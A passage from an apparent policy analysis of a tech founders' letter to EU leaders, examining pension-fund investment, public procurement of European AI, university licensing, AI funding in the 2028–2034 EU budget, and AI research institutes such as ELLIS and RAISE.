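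The €12.5 billion overstates the benefit to start-ups, because some of it went into funds that buy shares in publicly listed technology companies, and some institutions would probably have invested in start-ups anyway. It is also not yet clear what savers will earn, because funds from the first phase will not finish selling their holdings until the 2030s. That phase coincided with 2021, the best year on record for European start-up funding and therefore an expensive time to buy.

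Britain has pushed its pension funds harder. Rothschild & Co reports that 17 of the country's largest workplace pension funds have promised to put at least 10% of their main schemes into private assets by 2030, with at least half of that in Britain. But private assets include property and infrastructure, so a fund could keep its promise without investing in start-ups.

### The savings and investments union

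The signatories also ask leaders to "complete the single market for capital". The Commission launched its plan for this, the savings and investments union, in March 2025. Europeans keep about €10 trillion in bank deposits, and the Commission wants to make it easier and more attractive for them to invest part of that money.

In September 2025 the European Commission recommended that governments offer simple investment accounts with tax advantages. That November it proposed changes to EU law that would give workplace pension funds more confidence to buy shares, and it urged governments to enrol workers in supplementary pensions automatically. The following month it proposed giving an EU authority direct supervision of the largest exchanges and other market infrastructure, which national regulators now supervise separately. It is also reforming the rules for venture capital funds.

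Automatic enrolment could help the signatories' aim most, because it creates new long-term savings in countries that have few. It is also the slowest measure, since a scheme that starts in 2028 would take a decade or more to build up a large fund. Each government decides whether to start one. Investment taxes and most insolvency law would also stay national, so an investor in Amsterdam would still need advice on Greek law and tax before lending to a company in Athens.

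Under the union, leaders still could not order anyone to invest. Current EU law forbids governments from requiring insurers or workplace pension funds to buy particular kinds of assets, because managers must act in the interest of savers. When the signatories ask leaders to "mobilize" pension savings, they can only mean encouraging investment, unless they want that law changed.

### Governments as customers

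A large order from a public body can help a young company more than the same sum from an investor, because the founders give up no shares and other buyers see that a demanding customer trusts the product. Such orders would also address the other main reason founders gave the EIB for leaving, which was to find customers.

The signatories want governments to become anchor customers for European technology in general, and they also want the EU's own IT budgets to go specifically to AI providers.

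EU directives from 2014 require ministries to open most contracts for goods and services above €140,000 to competition across the EU. For cities, the threshold is €216,000. Public buyers may judge bids on quality and security as well as price, but they may not reject a bid because the company comes from another EU country. A preference for companies registered in the EU would achieve little, since Microsoft and Amazon sell through subsidiaries in Ireland and Luxembourg. Lawmakers would have to define "European" by who owns or controls the company, which could exclude start-ups with a new parent company in Delaware.

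The World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement also protects American companies, because the EU promised in it to open many of its public contracts to them. China does not belong to the agreement, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bidders from countries without such an agreement have no right to equal treatment. EU buyers can therefore exclude a Chinese AI supplier much more easily than an American one. The agreement has exceptions for essential security interests, and the United States negotiated the right to reserve some contracts for its own small businesses, a right the EU did not secure.

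Within these limits, buyers can still split a large contract into pieces that a small company can manage. They can also use an "innovation partnership", in which an authority pays a company to develop something new and then buys the result without a second tender. A third option is to set conditions that European suppliers meet more easily. The Commission did this in its €180 million cloud tender, which scored bidders on factors such as exposure to foreign law and control over the supply chain. That contract runs for up to six years, so it is worth at most €30 million a year, less than 3% of OVHcloud's revenue.

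The Commission planned a revision of the procurement directives and a Cloud and AI Development Act for 2026, as part of its work on technological sovereignty. Either could introduce an explicit European preference. Laws like these usually take more than a year to pass, so the 2014 rules will govern tenders for some time.

### The case for buying European, and against it

The EuroStack group made the fullest public case for dependable public demand in its letter of March 2025, which OVHcloud also signed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Dozens of tech firms urge EU to become more technologically independent* (2025), the group argued that such demand would encourage European suppliers to invest in better products. It wanted to begin with products "where Europe can already deliver", and predicted that reliance on foreign technology would otherwise become almost complete in less than three years,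 by early 2028. Matthew Hodgson, whose messaging company Element signed, told The Stack that money should lead to "real-world adoption rather than fragmented pilots".

Giving preference to European suppliers costs money when their products are more expensive. If a ministry gives European bidders a 10% advantage, a European offer of €1.08 million beats an equally good American one of €1 million, and taxpayers pay the extra €80,000. That may be worth paying to have a second supplier in case the first is cut off, but not if the European company relies on the order instead of improving its product.

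Quality is a bigger concern than price in some fields. A ministry can choose between strong European products for translation or speech, but if it wanted a European AI system to write software, it would have to accept a model far behind the best. The EuroStack group's condition of starting where Europe can deliver would avoid this problem, but The54's request about EU IT budgets has no such condition.

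The United States could retaliate if Europe favours its own companies. In December 2025 the American trade representative's office threatened measures against European service companies over EU digital policy, and it named Mistral AI, SAP and Spotify as firms that enjoy free access to the American market. A preference that won Mistral a few European contracts could lose it American customers. The EU had also told the United States in August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. DIGITALEUROPE's *Investing in Europe's AI & Critical Tech* (2025), an appeal from 41 chief executives and trade associations, takes a softer line, calling for larger European demand while "collaborating with our international partners".

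The strongest candidates for anchor contracts are therefore products that already compete well and services that a hospital or court could not do without. The signatories ask for whole budgets to go to European AI providers, which goes further than the evidence supports.

### University licences and computing time

The signatories also want "flexible IP licensing" and access to compute, so that more deep-tech companies (those built on new science or engineering) start in Europe. But Europe already has 45% of the world's deep-tech start-ups and only 17% of the funding, according to Heppel's *Europe builds 45 percent of deeptech startups. Why is capital flowing elsewhere?* (2026).

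In most EU countries a university owns what its employees invent. A professor who wants to start a company must first negotiate for the rights, and the university may ask for a fee, a share of sales or part of the company. If the university takes a large stake, the company can struggle to raise money later, because investors often avoid companies whose founders own too little to stay motivated. If investors buy 20% of the company in each of three rounds, founders who began with 95% end up with about 49%, but founders who began with 75% because the university took a quarter end up with about 38%.

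Norway provides unusually good evidence that researchers start more companies when they own their inventions. Until 2003 its university researchers owned their inventions outright. The government then gave universities the rights and about two-thirds of the income. The economists Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones found that, after the change, these researchers started about half as many companies and produced about half as many patents. Sweden still lets researchers own their inventions, while Germany stopped doing so in 2002. The effect may be weaker in AI, where a founder's knowledge and code often matter more than a patent.

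EU leaders have little direct control over the terms universities set for licences, royalties and shareholdings, because universities answer to national law and their own boards. In May 2025 the Commission promised a model for these terms, and it could make research grants depend on universities adopting them. The signatories do not say what "flexible" should mean.

The EU has more direct control over compute. Start-ups can apply for free time on public supercomputers through centres called AI factories, which are smaller than the planned gigafactories. In 2025 the middle tier of this scheme offered up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 100 chips for three weeks. A small company can adapt an existing model with that. The Chinese company DeepSeek used almost 2.8 million chip-hours, about 56 times as much, to train its V3 model in 2024.

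Free computing time can delay a start-up's search for large investors, since chips are one of the main things AI companies raise money to buy. But it seldom ends the search, because a company needs chips every day to serve its customers and has to rent or buy more as it gains customers.

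## How much public money is at stake in the EU's 2028–2034 budget?

The letter's third priority involves much larger sums than free computing time. The signatories ask for "a dedicated, ambitious allocation for AI" in two funds that the Commission proposed in July 2025, the European Competitiveness Fund and the next research framework programme. Together the funds would receive about €409 billion over seven years, out of a total budget of nearly €2 trillion. The proposal reserves none of that money for AI, and successive drafts since June have reduced the total.

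### What the two funds would pay for

The European Competitiveness Fund would merge 14 programmes, including Digital Europe, the space programme and the European Defence Fund. It would support new technologies from applied research to mass production. Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme* breaks down the Commission's proposal by policy area.

| Policy area | Seven-year sum | Share of the fund |
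|---|---|---|
| Resilience and security, defence industry and space | €130.7 billion | 56% |
| Digital leadership | €54.8 billion | 23% |
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | €26.2 billion | 11% |
| Health, biotechnology, agriculture and bioeconomy | €22.6 billion | 10% |

The digital line covers AI along with chips, quantum computing, telecoms networks, cybersecurity and digital skills. The €54.8 billion seems to include part of a general reserve that the Council of ministers lists separately. Without that part, the line would be about €51 billion.

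Horizon Europe, the EU's research framework programme, would receive €175 billion. Its current budget is €95.5 billion, according to EERA's *EU budget and Horizon Europe discussions progress swiftly ahead of intense negotiations* (2025). Some reports describe a Competitiveness Fund of €409 billion, but the unofficial dashboard *EU Multiannual Financial Framework 2028–2034* shows that this figure includes Horizon Europe. Without it, the fund would have €234 billion.

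AI companies could apply under several of these headings. A company that writes software for military drones might get defence money, for example, and a university might get research grants for work on language models. AI could therefore receive more or less than the amount in the digital line.

### What a reserved share would change

Digital Europe's €2.1 billion for AI was about 27% of its original budget. As a rough guide, a dedicated AI allocation with the same share of the new digital line would be worth about €15 billion, or €2.1 billion a year. AI would then receive as much each year as it did from Digital Europe over seven years.

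A reserved share would stop officials from spending the money on telecoms networks or chip factories when those had stronger lobbies, and it would make public funding more predictable for investors. But it would not increase the total budget, and it would commit governments in 2027 to a division of spending that might look wrong by 2033, in a field that has changed greatly in the past three years.

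Reserving money for AI would be harder in the research programme, Horizon Europe. Part of its budget goes to the European Research Council, which chooses projects on scientific merit and lets researchers propose their own subjects. A fixed share for AI there would conflict with the signatories' wish for science "governed by scientific excellence". Parliament's research committee has also warned against any weakening of the council's independence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). An AI share would therefore have to come mainly from the parts of the programme that support joint projects with industry and young companies. Those parts made up about two-thirds of the programme in the June draft of the budget deal.

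That draft, published as the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), already includes another measure the signatories might welcome. It would let the Competitiveness Fund restrict some awards to EU entities, or favour them, where this protects the Union's economic interests and autonomy. A company like DeepL could gain more from that clause than from a share of funding reserved for AI, which American suppliers could also win.

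### AI gigafactories

The EU is allocating less to AI Gigafactories than the "tens of billions of euros" the signatories credit it with. The Commission wants up to five of these data centres, each with around 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips and costing €3–5 billion. Under a regulation that governments adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. The host countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and companies and investors supply the rest.

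If the whole €20 billion planned for gigafactories counted as computing equipment, the EU would pay at most €3.4 billion. If the host countries matched that, private investors would have to provide the remaining €13.2 billion. The "tens of billions" is the hoped-for total, and most of it would have to come from companies that have not yet committed it.

The Commission began with an informal call for ideas, which closed in June 2025. It received 76 responses from 16 countries, proposing 60 sites and at least three million chips, six times as many as five gigafactories would hold. The responses did not commit anyone to invest. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which already buys Europe's public supercomputers, is responsible for the formal competition. The Commission planned to open the competition by the end of 2025, then postponed it to 2026. Large data centres usually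 take about two years to build, so even a winner chosen this month would probably not have its gigafactory fully running before the new budget starts in 2028.

If each chip did about twice the work of an H100, five gigafactories would add around one million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, slightly more than the EU has now. They would have much less effect on Europe's share of world capacity, because the world total is growing fast.

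A gigafactory would also need customers to attract private investors. It would have to compete for them with Microsoft and Amazon, which can spread their costs over far more equipment. The earlier request for anchor customers is therefore tied to the investment request, because a long contract to sell computing time to public bodies would make it easier for a consortium to borrow.

### A week of American spending

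The signatories invite readers to compare the EU budget with spending by American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together are expected to spend about €650 billion in 2026. The table shows the Commission's original sums divided by seven to give a yearly average.

| EU budget line | Average per year | Share of the four companies' 2026 spending | Equivalent days of their spending |
|---|---|---|---|
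| AI, at 27% of the digital line | €2.1 billion | 0.3% | about 1 |
| Whole digital line | €7.8 billion | 1.2% | 4 |
| Horizon Europe | €25 billion | 4% | 14 |
| Whole Competitiveness Fund | €33.5 billion | 5% | 19 |

The signatories are right about the difference in scale. Even if the EU spent its whole digital budget line on AI, the four companies would spend as much in less than a week.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets public money against private investment. Companies, not the American government, pay for most of these data centres. They build them because they expect to sell computing power and AI services, and they could cut back quickly if sales disappointed. An EU budget line could be useful without matching their spending. It might pay for things that companies underfund, such as basic research, or for a small amount of capacity that public services could rely on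 in an emergency.

### How much private money would each public euro need to attract?

The signatories expect private investors to supply most of the money, but do not say how much they expect for each euro of public money. Europe's total investment, public and private, would have to be about €65 billion a year to reach a tenth of what the four American companies are spending this year, and about €163 billion a year to reach a quarter.

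| EU money for AI per year | Private euros per EU euro to reach a tenth | Private euros per EU euro to reach a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| €2.1 billion (27% of the digital line) | 30 | 76 |
| €7.8 billion (whole digital line) | 7 | 20 |
| €33.5 billion (whole Competitiveness Fund) | 1 | 4 |

The EU has claimed ratios of this kind before, using guarantees instead of grants. In 2015 it created the European Fund for Strategic Investments, often called the Juncker Plan, and promised to absorb some of the losses if projects failed. That let the European Investment Bank lend about three times the value of the EU's guarantee and the bank's own contribution combined. The bank expected each euro it lent to be part of about five euros of total investment, which gave the plan its advertised ratio of 15. By the end of 2021 the bank reported that approved projects would bring about €524 billion of investment,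 above the target of €500 billion.

The scheme that followed, InvestEU, had a guarantee of €26.2 billion and a target of €372 billion in investment, or about €14 for each euro guaranteed. The EU does not expect every project to fail, so it holds only part of a guarantee in cash. For InvestEU it set aside about 40%, so each euro of budget money was supposed to lead to about €35 of investment. At that rate, €2.1 billion a year would support €75 billion of AI investment, more than a tenth of the American figure.

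There are good reasons not to expect this from AI. These ratios count the full cost of every supported project, including money from national public banks and investments that companies would have made anyway. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2019 that the Juncker Plan's reported figures sometimes overstated the extra investment. Some of the plan's loans had replaced other EU and European Investment Bank finance.

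The ratio also depends on the type of project. A guarantee works well for a wind farm, which can sell electricity under a 25-year contract. AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, and a new data centre may have no customers under contract. Lenders would want the EU to carry more of that risk, which would lower the ratio.

The gigafactories give a more realistic estimate, because they are the EU's own plan for financing AI equipment. If the EU pays 17% and the host countries pay the same, private investors put in just under €4 for every €1 from the EU. At that ratio, €2.1 billion a year from the EU would bring total investment to about €12 billion a year, less than 2% of what the four American companies spend. Spending the whole digital line this way would bring the total to about €46 billion a year, or 7%.

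Most of the Competitiveness Fund would not go into guarantees. The June draft from the Council of the EU requires only €17 billion of the fund to go through the new version of InvestEU and caps the guarantee for investment inside the EU at €70 billion. AI would have to share that guarantee with clean energy, medicine, defence and everything else the fund supports. To get a high ratio for AI, The54 would need to ask for a share of the guarantee as well as a share of the grants, which the letter does not do.

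### Is Costa's total €1.58 trillion or €1.78 trillion?

News reports give two totals for the budget that António Costa, the European Council's president, proposed on 21 November, and both are correct. Público's *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026) gives €1.58 trillion at constant 2025 prices. The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026) gives €1.78 trillion at current prices, which is the amount the EU would actually spend, including expected inflation.

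The Council's June draft puts Horizon Europe at €148.6 billion in 2025 prices. ERA Portal Austria's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026) gives the same allocation as €167.9 billion in current prices, 13% more. The draft normally assumes inflation of 2% a year, so something costing €100 in 2025 would cost about €106 in 2028 and €120 in 2034. Adding 13% to €1.58 trillion gives almost exactly €1.78 trillion.

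Comparing a figure in 2025 prices with one in current prices makes Costa's cut look twice as large as it is. Xinhua's *EU leaders weigh smaller long-term budget, Ukraine funding at Brussels summit* (2026) places his €1.58 trillion, in 2025 prices, beside the Commission's "nearly 2 trillion", in current prices, which suggests a cut of about a fifth. When both figures use the same prices, the cut is about 10%. The Irish proposal of October causes the same confusion, because The Irish Times' *EU presidency proposes 8% cut to 2028-2034 EU budget to €1.6tn* (2026) uses 2025 prices, while The Brussels Times' figure of €1.83 trillion is in current prices.

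| Proposal | Total, 2025 prices | Total, current prices | Horizon Europe, current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1.76 trillion | €1.99 trillion | €175 billion |
| Cyprus, June 2026 | €1.73 trillion | about €1.95 trillion | €168 billion |
| Ireland, October 2026 | €1.62 trillion | €1.83 trillion | about €158 billion |
| Costa, November 2026 | €1.58 trillion | €1.78 trillion | €150–173 billion, depending on the price basis |

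### Why the cuts fall on technology

Cyprus chaired the Council of ministers in the first half of 2026 and published the first draft with figures on 11 June. The draft cut the total budget by 2%, but cut the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe by about 4% each. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency unveils Negotiating Box with figures* reported that the draft largely spared farming and regional development. About 15 eastern and southern countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland, wanted to protect regional funds.

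Research and technology are politically easier to cut, according to Science|Business, because nobody knows in advance which companies and universities will win grants from Horizon Europe or the Competitiveness Fund. Much of the money for farming and regions, by contrast, comes in national allocations, so prime ministers know before the vote roughly how much each country will get. The budget is also crowded. In the June draft, farm income support alone would get at least €261 billion in 2025 prices, compared with €199 billion for the Competitiveness Fund. Repaying the money the EU borrowed during the pandemic would take €149 billion, as much as Horizon Europe.

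Ireland took over the chair in July and presented its compromise on 10 October. The Brussels Times' *Ireland proposes €140 billion EU budget cut* (2026) reported that the draft cut the budget by 8% overall while again protecting farm and regional money. The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026) cites Carla Tavares, one of Parliament's budget negotiators, as saying that it cut competitiveness funding by 12.8% compared with the Commission's plan. Parliament's negotiators rejected the draft, and national leaders failed to agree on it later that month.

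Costa's plan would give research more money than the 2021–2027 budget, but less than the Commission proposed. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) reports that the plan would raise spending on competitiveness by 120% and on Horizon Europe by 57% compared with 2021–2027.

How much Horizon Europe would lose depends on whether the 57% allows for inflation. If it does not, the programme would get about €150 billion, a seventh less than the Commission proposed and also less than Ireland offered. If it does, the programme would get about €173 billion, almost as much as the Commission proposed. The lower figure fits better with a plan that cuts the total budget further than Ireland did, though Costa may have moved some money back into research.

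The 120% figure for competitiveness is an even weaker guide to AI spending. Costa would increase defence spending by 232%, and more than half of the Competitiveness Fund was already for defence, security and space. The fund could therefore grow a lot without the digital budget line growing at the same rate.

EU leaders have cut proposed research funding at this stage before. In July 2020, after four days of talks on the current budget, they gave Horizon Europe €80.9 billion, 14% less than the proposed €94.4 billion (Moran, 2020, *‘Shrinking’ Horizon as EU leaders cut R&D funding*).

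### The November summit

Leaders met on 26 November for a summit that Costa had planned to last two days. They ended it early the next day after more than 12 hours of talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026).

| Country | Position at the summit |
|---|---|
| Germany | Deeper cuts, with more emphasis on defence and security |
| Sweden | A smaller budget, with the same emphasis as Germany |
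| France | Against the proposed cuts, which President Emmanuel Macron called a "strategic mistake" |
| Italy | More money for farming and regional development |
| Spain | More money for farming and regional development |

None of these positions matches the letter well. Germany and Sweden want the EU to spend less on its traditional policies, which could free money for technology, but they also want a smaller total and put defence first. Italy and Spain want to spend more, but on farms and regions. France comes closest because it opposes the cuts. It is also home to Mistral AI and several of the signatories' companies.

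Germany's position matters most because it is the largest contributor. In May it called the Commission's plan unaffordable, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said on arriving at the summit that "the overall figure is still too high". But Germany has also made modernising the budget a condition of any agreement, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute. An AI allocation could help Merz show that the budget had been modernised, provided the money came from cuts elsewhere in the budget.

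The talks also went badly for reasons unrelated to AI. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria boycotted some of Costa's small-group meetings because they objected to the format. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, called the proposal "absolutely unacceptable", complaining that too little of the money would go to member states. Costa also wants five new sources of EU income, including a levy on large digital companies. Every government would have to approve them.

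The leaders will try again on 17–18 December, and Merz has said the meeting could run over. Macron has said he could not conclude a deal after 31 December because of France's 2027 presidential election. The Italian and Dutch prime ministers do not accept a deadline. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported serious doubt that the leaders will agree this year.

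Parliament could then refuse its consent. Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026) reported the day before the summit that members would not approve the budget unless it grew. On 10 November, Parliament's research committee backed €200 billion for Horizon Europe by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. This was eight days before the first press reports about the letter. If the signatories want an AI share in the research law, they will now have to persuade the full Parliament or the negotiators of the final text.

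### Will what is not secured now "not exist before 2035"?

The EU can add projects between long-term budgets, as it did with the gigafactories. Whether it could add an AI fund of the size The54 want depends on where the money would come from.

Revising the whole budget is the most direct way, but the last revision left researchers worse off. In 2023 the Commission asked for €10 billion of new money for strategic technologies, including AI. In February 2024 leaders agreed to provide €1.5 billion, all of it for defence, and took €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe to help pay for other priorities.

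Moving money between programmes is easier. The June draft would let a programme's total rise or fall by up to 20% over the seven years, compared with 15% now. A 20% change to the Competitiveness Fund would be about €40 billion in 2025 prices, nearly as much as the fund's digital line. Any increase would have to fit under the spending ceilings, so another programme would usually lose money. The 20% figure was still in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark figures they have not settled.

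The draft includes a reserve of €2 billion a year for unforeseen needs and would let the EU carry unused room under one year's spending ceiling into later years. AI would compete for both with natural disasters, wars and other emergencies. The yearly budgets offer less, and the sums disputed for 2026 were small compared with the scale the letter proposes. The Council of ministers tried to cut Horizon Europe by €211 million, but Parliament won an increase of €20 million over the Commission's proposal, according to Science|Business' *EU governments say they want to reduce spending*.

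Governments can also redirect the regional money they have already received. In its mid-term review of regional funds, the EU encouraged them to spend more on competitiveness and defence (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). A country could use this money for a data centre or an AI institute without waiting for a new budget, but it would have to give up another project, such as a road or a training scheme.

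If leaders fail to agree on the budget before 2028, the 2027 ceilings carry over, which would protect existing spending better than new plans. The draft 2027 budget gives Horizon Europe €12.8 billion, about half the yearly average that the Commission proposed for the next programme. Even if lawmakers extended Horizon Europe in time, its budget would stay roughly the same, and the Competitiveness Fund could not start until they passed the law establishing it. A long delay would therefore hurt The54's cause more than a mediocre deal, unless it led to a much larger share of the budget.

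The 2035 claim does not hold for national money. EU countries together could raise about €19 billion a year by spending 0.1% of their GDP on AI, more than twice the yearly digital line. They could do this in any year without unanimous agreement, although EU state aid rules limit what they may give to companies. The richest countries would spend most of the money. Germany could pay for its own gigafactory with little EU help, but Estonia could not, so a weak EU budget would most hurt the smaller countries whose founders and scientists also signed the letter.

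## Would new AI institutes keep researchers in Europe?

National governments could start on the letter's fourth priority, flagship AI institutes, without waiting for the next EU budget, although the signatories want the EU to share the cost. The institutes would have guaranteed computing power and close ties to European technology companies. The signatories believe that Europe educates many of the best AI researchers, "yet too often they do their best work for foreign companies".

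Researchers can work for a foreign company without leaving Europe. A French researcher who joins Google in Paris still pays French tax, trains younger colleagues and may later start a company nearby. Two of Mistral AI's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta's Paris laboratory, and the third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind. The signatories' complaint covers both researchers like these and those who move to California, though Europe loses much less when researchers stay.

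### Where researchers go, and why

The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, formerly the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It defined them as people with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and treated the country of their first degree as their origin. In its 2019 sample, roughly 18% of researchers had earned that degree in Europe, but only about 10% worked there. The gap was smaller in the 2022 sample. These are net figures, so people arriving from India or China partly offset the Europeans who left. The count also misses researchers who stop publishing, as many do when they join companies that keep their methods secret.

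Across all fields, most researchers stay in Europe. The European Commission's *End of fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* reports that 69% of former fellows of the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme still lived or worked in the EU two years after their fellowships, and another 11% were in Britain. The fellows work in every field and many come from outside Europe, so the share of European AI researchers who stay could be different. It is probably lower, because few other fields have foreign employers that pay so much.

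In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, about where they would consider moving and why. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities, ahead of lifestyle, politics and personal relationships. American politics may matter more now. When Nature polled its readers in March 2025, three-quarters of the American-based scientists who answered were considering leaving, many of them for Europe or Canada. But readers chose whether to take part, few of them worked in AI, and those considering leaving may not go.

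### Pay and computing power

A full professor's basic salary in Baden-Württemberg, the German state that includes Tübingen, is roughly €100,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The signatories most want to keep the few researchers in Europe who could get such a job.

Many scientists will accept lower pay for more freedom. The economist Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists with several job offers gave up around a quarter of their pay for jobs that let them do and publish science. That is still much smaller than a pay cut of nine-tenths. American universities also struggle to keep researchers. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 AI professors at North American universities who went to work for companies, some of them part-time, between 2004 and 2018. Part of the problem the signatories describe therefore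 also affects universities outside Europe.

Universities in general are also short of computing power. In a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Europe's largest public machine for AI, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 advanced chips, which scientists of all kinds share. Elon Musk's company xAI had around 200,000 at a single site in Memphis by 2025.

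### The ELLIS network and its two institutes

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began in 2018 as a network of machine-learning researchers. It works mainly through "units", groups of researchers who collaborate while remaining employed by existing universities and laboratories. In October 2026 ELLIS announced five new units, bringing the total to 49. It also reported 701 Fellows and Scholars, its senior and early-career scientists, in 25 countries, with Britain among the five best represented in the latest intake. Its annual report for 2025 lists 1,584 joint papers by members and describes a culture of volunteering that ELLIS now wants to supplement with full-time staff. Members gain collaborators and doctoral students, but not a higher salary.

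The institutes that the signatories take as their model are a separate and much smaller part of ELLIS. There are only two.

| | Tübingen | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | November 2025 |
| Main funding | €100 million over ten years from the Hector Foundation | €10 million a year from the government, 2025–2028, plus €6 million to set up |
| Other funding | €25 million from Baden-Württemberg | €10 million from Peter Sarlin's foundation |
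| Organisation | Non-profit company | Partnership of universities, coordinated by Aalto University |
| Group leaders | Four at first, with up to 15 planned | Ten recruited by late 2025 |

The German figures come from Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* and the Finnish ones from ELLIS (2024). Hans-Werner Hector, whose foundation pays for most of the Tübingen institute, co-founded the software company SAP. Sarlin co-founded Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. Neither institute relies mainly on EU money, so the signatories are proposing a new way to fund the model. The existing funding is not very durable, since the Finnish government's pledge ends in 2028.

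Private money gives Tübingen more freedom over pay. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* attributes the institute's "globally competitive overall packages" to private funding. Group leaders get initial six-year contracts and do not have to teach. They can also hold a post at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems or, if they are senior enough, at the local university. In Finland the posts are professorships at the partner universities. These positions are more secure but leave the institute less independent. The Finnish institute also offers easy access to LUMI, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, according to ELLIS (2026).

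Recruitment has begun well. Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators* reports 360 applications for the first nine posts. In Tübingen, four group leaders arrived in autumn 2023, according to Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*, and two more followed in mid-2025. But not every recruit is new to Europe. ELLIS Institute Tübingen describes Jakob Macke, another group leader there, as a central figure in the city's existing research community. The institute may have stopped him from leaving, or he may have stayed anyway. Nobody can tell how many researchers the institutes have kept in Europe without knowing what other offers the recruits had.

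### RAISE, the EU's virtual institute

The Commission launched its own scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in November 2025. It is mainly meant to help scientists use AI in fields such as medicine and materials research, with a smaller part for research on AI itself. According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, the pilot costs €107 million, and €600 million from Horizon Europe will pay for access to AI gigafactories.

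ELLIS calls RAISE a €3 billion programme, but that figure probably comes from the Commission's target for all yearly Horizon Europe spending on AI, which CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* puts at the same amount. The part of RAISE closest to what The54 want is a pilot network of institutes doing fundamental AI research. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists €17 million for it, little more than Tübingen's average budget for one year.

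RAISE has no campus. Researchers in the pilot network would stay with their current employers but supervise doctoral students together and follow a common research programme. RAISE could therefore improve their access to data and computing power without changing their pay. Participating institutions can own the results, but CORDIS's *Apply AI* requires them to notify the EU authorities before selling the results or licensing them exclusively. The authorities can object for up to four years after the project ends. This would interest the signatories because it gives Brussels a way to stop a foreign company from buying publicly funded work.

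Foreign companies are nevertheless helping to supply the scheme. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia and Google DeepMind, along with Mistral AI, among the first to pledge models, computing power or other support. Better tools may help researchers do their work in Europe, but they could also familiarise young researchers with the companies most likely to hire them away.

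### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a larger AI institute. Its 25 member states share the cost of equipment that none would build alone. In 2024 von der Leyen promised an AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes RAISE as "a CERN for AI", but RAISE is a virtual institute with no large machine of its own, so the comparison is weak.

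The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence* proposes something closer to the original. The think tank wants a central site where leading researchers would build trustworthy general-purpose AI, and projects run by teams across Europe. It argues that the organisation should be legally independent of the Commission so it can pay competitive wages. In 2024 it put the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing. Giorgio Parisi and Pierluigi Contucci's manifesto for a European centre and Donald Tusk's proposed research centre are similar ideas.

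| Scheme | Purpose | Cost | Location | Ownership of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institutes | Fundamental AI research | €125 million over ten years in Tübingen; €56 million so far in Finland | One site in Germany; several universities in Finland | Usually the employer in Germany; the university or the inventor in Finland, depending on who pays |
| RAISE pilot | AI for science, and some research on AI itself | €107 million, plus €600 million for computing access | Virtual network | The participating institutions, with EU controls on some transfers |
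| "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | €30–35 billion over three years | A central site and distributed projects | Not settled |
| The letter's flagship institutes | Keeping and attracting AI talent | No figure | Not specified | Not specified |

CERN attracts physicists partly because nobody else has a comparable collider. The think tank cites an estimate that 70% of the world's leading particle physicists have gone there. An AI institute would have to compete with Google and OpenAI, which already have more computing power and pay far better. Deciding who owns the results would also be harder. CERN must publish its results, which suits particle physics, but an AI institute that published everything would give its models to American and Chinese competitors as well as to European companies. If it kept them private, it would lose some of the openness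 that draws scientists to public research.

### Thirty-five national models

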